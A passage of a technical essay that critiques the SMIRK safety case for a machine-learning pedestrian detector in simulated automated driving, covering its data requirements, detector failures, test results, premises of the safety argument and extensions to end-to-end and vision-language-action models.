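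The weakest step in this chain is the one from the hazard to the numbers. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate. Other projects have the same difficulty. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component, an assumption that does not hold for Level 3 systems.

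### Data from eight simulated people

Twenty data requirements follow from these limits. They cover the camera's position, the types of pedestrian, their pace, angle and distance, partial views, and the accuracy of the labels. A traceability table links them to the requirements on the network. In that table, the limit on missed pedestrians depends only on the requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD.

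The simulator's catalogue has eight suitable figures: three men and three women in various clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure walks or runs through 616 scripted scenarios, which vary in direction, speed and starting position. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, serve as out-of-distribution objects.

Borg and colleagues split the data by figure, so that no figure appears in both training and testing. They trained on two men and a woman, with cylinders as examples of things to ignore. An independent team then verified the network on another woman, the child and the construction worker, together with cubes and pyramids. The split prevents the leakage between training and test data that can occur when both contain recordings from the same streets. However, the 208,884 verification images show only three people, a very small sample of human appearance.

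The data also do not meet their own specification. They should include pedestrians at every speed from standing still to 15 km/h, but the scripts move everyone at 1 to 4 metres per second (3.6 to 14.4 km/h), so nobody stands still. The paper cites the variety of bounding-box shapes as evidence for this requirement, but that variety cannot show whether any pedestrians are stationary. The "occluded" pedestrians are all at the edge of the image, because the ODD contains nothing that could hide them.

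### The requirement that the network missed

The network alone produced twice as many false positives as allowed, and four times as many on the earlier internal test data, which included cones and spheres. Borg and colleagues treat this as proof that SMIRK needs the detector. Adding the detector brought the false positive rate well below the limit, and it rejected every simple shape.

That is a legitimate answer, because the requirement applies to the network and detector together. But a false positive here is any predicted box that overlaps the labelled one too little, so a badly placed box on a real child counts as one, even though braking would be right. The rate also depends on the mix of images. Since 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian, a limit of 0.1% per image would allow the network to detect a nonexistent pedestrian in about one in 30 of the others.

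With the detector added, the component fails the requirement on sequences as written, although the network alone passes. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and the complete component had them in 2.3%. The paper's results table lists this as a pass because it uses an unexplained limit of 3%.

The results by slice show where the extra misses come from. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for all distances.

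| Verification images | Pedestrians | Missed by the network | Missed with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone cut off by the image edge | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

The detector added 2,762 misses, and 92% of them were images of the construction worker. The paper lists these images under "males", but he is the only man in the verification data. Every added miss was within 50 metres. About a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images in that range should show him, since each figure follows the same scripts. SMIRK therefore misses him in roughly 9% of those images, above the 7% limit.

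Borg and colleagues analysed the child separately because it was the most troublesome slice, and found that nearly all of those misses were beyond 80 metres. They did not do this for the construction worker. The most likely explanation is that his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data. He is an ordinary part of the ODD and the network recognises him almost perfectly, but the detector rejects him as unfamiliar. A single rejection can also affect the whole encounter, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to treat that object as an anomaly.

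### Two collisions in tests that SMIRK passed

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated all of them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It began braking for every pedestrian as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 scenarios.

The other two still count as passes because the test requires only that SMIRK starts to brake. In one, a woman runs towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slows only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. Full braking in the second or so before impact should reduce its speed by several metres per second, so the short distance alone does not seem to explain the result.

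Borg and colleagues report that the scenarios cover every pair of values, but 25 scenarios cannot include all 30 pairs of six figures and five walking directions. The published list contains 21 of them. Only one scenario has someone moving straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended at 15.99 metres per second.

### The argument in five premises

SMIRK's diagrams follow the AMLAS stages, but the argument can also be written as five premises. If all five hold, the car responds safely to inputs its developers covered and to inputs they did not.

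| Premise | Evidence in SMIRK | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The described domain matches the road | The simulator contains only what the scripts put there | The evidence does not apply to a real road |
| 2. The data cover that domain | Scripts combine speeds, angles and distances for every figure | Nobody stands still, and there are only eight figures |
| 3. Performance is adequate in every cell | The network finds most pedestrians among three new figures | It misses 16% of people at the image edge |
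| 4. The car detects inputs outside the domain | The detector rejected all the simple shapes | Nobody tested the final detector on realistic objects |
| 5. The fallback is safe | The hazard workshop judged that a driver can brake in time | There were no tests with drivers |

Within the simulator, premise 4 is the weakest. Its evidence comes from tests on a few geometric shapes, and the out-of-distribution detector wrongly rejects a person inside the domain. The detector also runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so if fog makes the network miss someone, the detector never receives the image. An earlier version checked the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not distinguish shapes from people. The final version checks only the area around the detected object and is switched off within 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

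Henriksson designed this detector, and his thesis lists the role of such detectors in a safety argument as future work. That role needs care because, in SMIRK, the same rejection that prevents ghost braking also prevents braking for an unfamiliar person, so the fallback protects against only one of the two hazards.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Salay and Czarnecki suggest a way to rely less on detection. They divide unseen inputs into known unknowns, whose labels follow automatically from known examples, and unknown unknowns, which are all the rest. Their coverage argument is that safety-relevant inputs are very likely to be either known or known unknowns. If so, errors on unknown unknowns are too rare to affect safety.

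The following bound shows what this requires:

λ ≤ e + u (m + (1 − m) f)

Here λ is the share of encounters that the car handles dangerously, and e is the share that are known or known unknowns and that the car still handles dangerously. The share of encounters that are unknown unknowns is u. The detector misses a share m of these, and the fallback fails in a share f of those it detects.

Suppose e is 0.005%, u is 0.1%, m is 20% and f is 5%. The bound is then 0.029%, nearly three times a limit of 0.01%, and most of it comes from unknown unknowns. If u were 0.005%, the car would meet the limit without a detector. But showing that u is this low takes about 60,000 random encounters with no unknown unknowns. In the earlier example of a heavy tail, 1% of encounters involved unusual objects, so the team would probably find one within the first few hundred.

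The argument also needs evidence about e, because a network can fail on known unknowns as well as on unfamiliar views. SMIRK's construction worker is arguably a known unknown, since changing someone's clothes does not change the label "pedestrian". But the complete component misses him far more often than the network alone does, so e should include a detector's false alarms.

To find unknown unknowns before release, Salay and Czarnecki suggest simulating rare events and generating inputs near the boundary of a class. They also mention running two different autopilots in one car and saving the moments when their outputs differ. Two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

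### What would change in a production car

With real sensors, premise 1 needs evidence from the road. In SMIRK's simulator, little besides the clouds varies from one scenario to the next, every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the labels come directly from the simulation. A production team has to deal with dirty lenses, labelling errors, and objects that may resemble a person, such as billboards and mannequins. The number of cells also grows quickly. Ten classes with eight appearances each, in nine combinations of weather and light, would turn SMIRK's 4,928 pedestrian scenarios into 443,520, each still with only one object.

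Recent work on ISO/PAS 8800 fills in parts of such a case. The case study by Abbaspour and colleagues traces data requirements back to requirements on the AI system, and uses simulated scenes to add shadows, which the network is known to mistake for obstacles. But it reports no results from a trained network, whereas SMIRK's case extends to braking. One of the case study's checks also fails any pedestrian who is more than 70% hidden, which excludes the people who are hardest to see.

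The safety case for a production system also has to change after release. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements partly from weaknesses found in operation. SMIRK is a simulator project, so it has no such findings. Loba and colleagues attach measurable indicators to individual claims, such as how often their truck fails to detect snowfall. If that rate crosses its threshold, the developers look for the cause and may have to restrict the ODD, change the sensors or revise the argument. For SMIRK, a good indicator would be the share of construction workers the detector rejects.

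### Models without separate perception outputs

An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. Salay and Czarnecki excluded such models from their analysis, which assumes that machine learning implements individual components with well-defined functions. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish several families of end-to-end models. Models such as UniAD and VAD still produce intermediate outputs, so a team can measure recall for each class and view. These measurements are only partial evidence, because the planner may still misuse a correct detection.

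Other models have no explicit perception task. The team can still count conditions and views, since these describe the inputs, and it still needs labels to know what each test contains. But it can't measure recall, so premise 3 has to be about driving, for example whether the car leaves enough room for a crouching pedestrian. Each encounter then gives one result instead of one per image, so SMIRK's verification images would yield 1,888 results, one for each scenario. Failures would also be harder to explain, because these models don't produce a record like the changing classifications that investigators of the Tempe crash could follow second by second.

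*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that vision-language-action models, which combine images and language to choose driving actions, may invent objects and brake for them, or fail to detect pedestrians. SMIRK has the same two hazards. These models can also produce text that looks like a perception output, such as "pedestrian ahead, slowing down", but the text is not necessarily evidence of what caused the action. Salay and Czarnecki accept explanations as a basis for assurance only if they describe the model's actual reasoning, which excludes learned justifications that merely resemble what a person would say.

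Researchers are starting to build safety arguments for these models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops templates from the SimLingo system. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) uses a fact check so that the influence of reasoning on a planner can be verified for a safety argument. However, when two learned components received the reasoning as input, their choices changed but the driving did not improve. A correct description of the scene is therefore weak evidence that the car will drive well.

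*VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of using vision-language models in driving and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure. Its own approach puts a safety envelope around the driving. For an end-to-end car, the team could add an independent obstacle detector with authority to brake and test its outputs cell by cell. The team would still need driving tests for hazards that are not obstacles.
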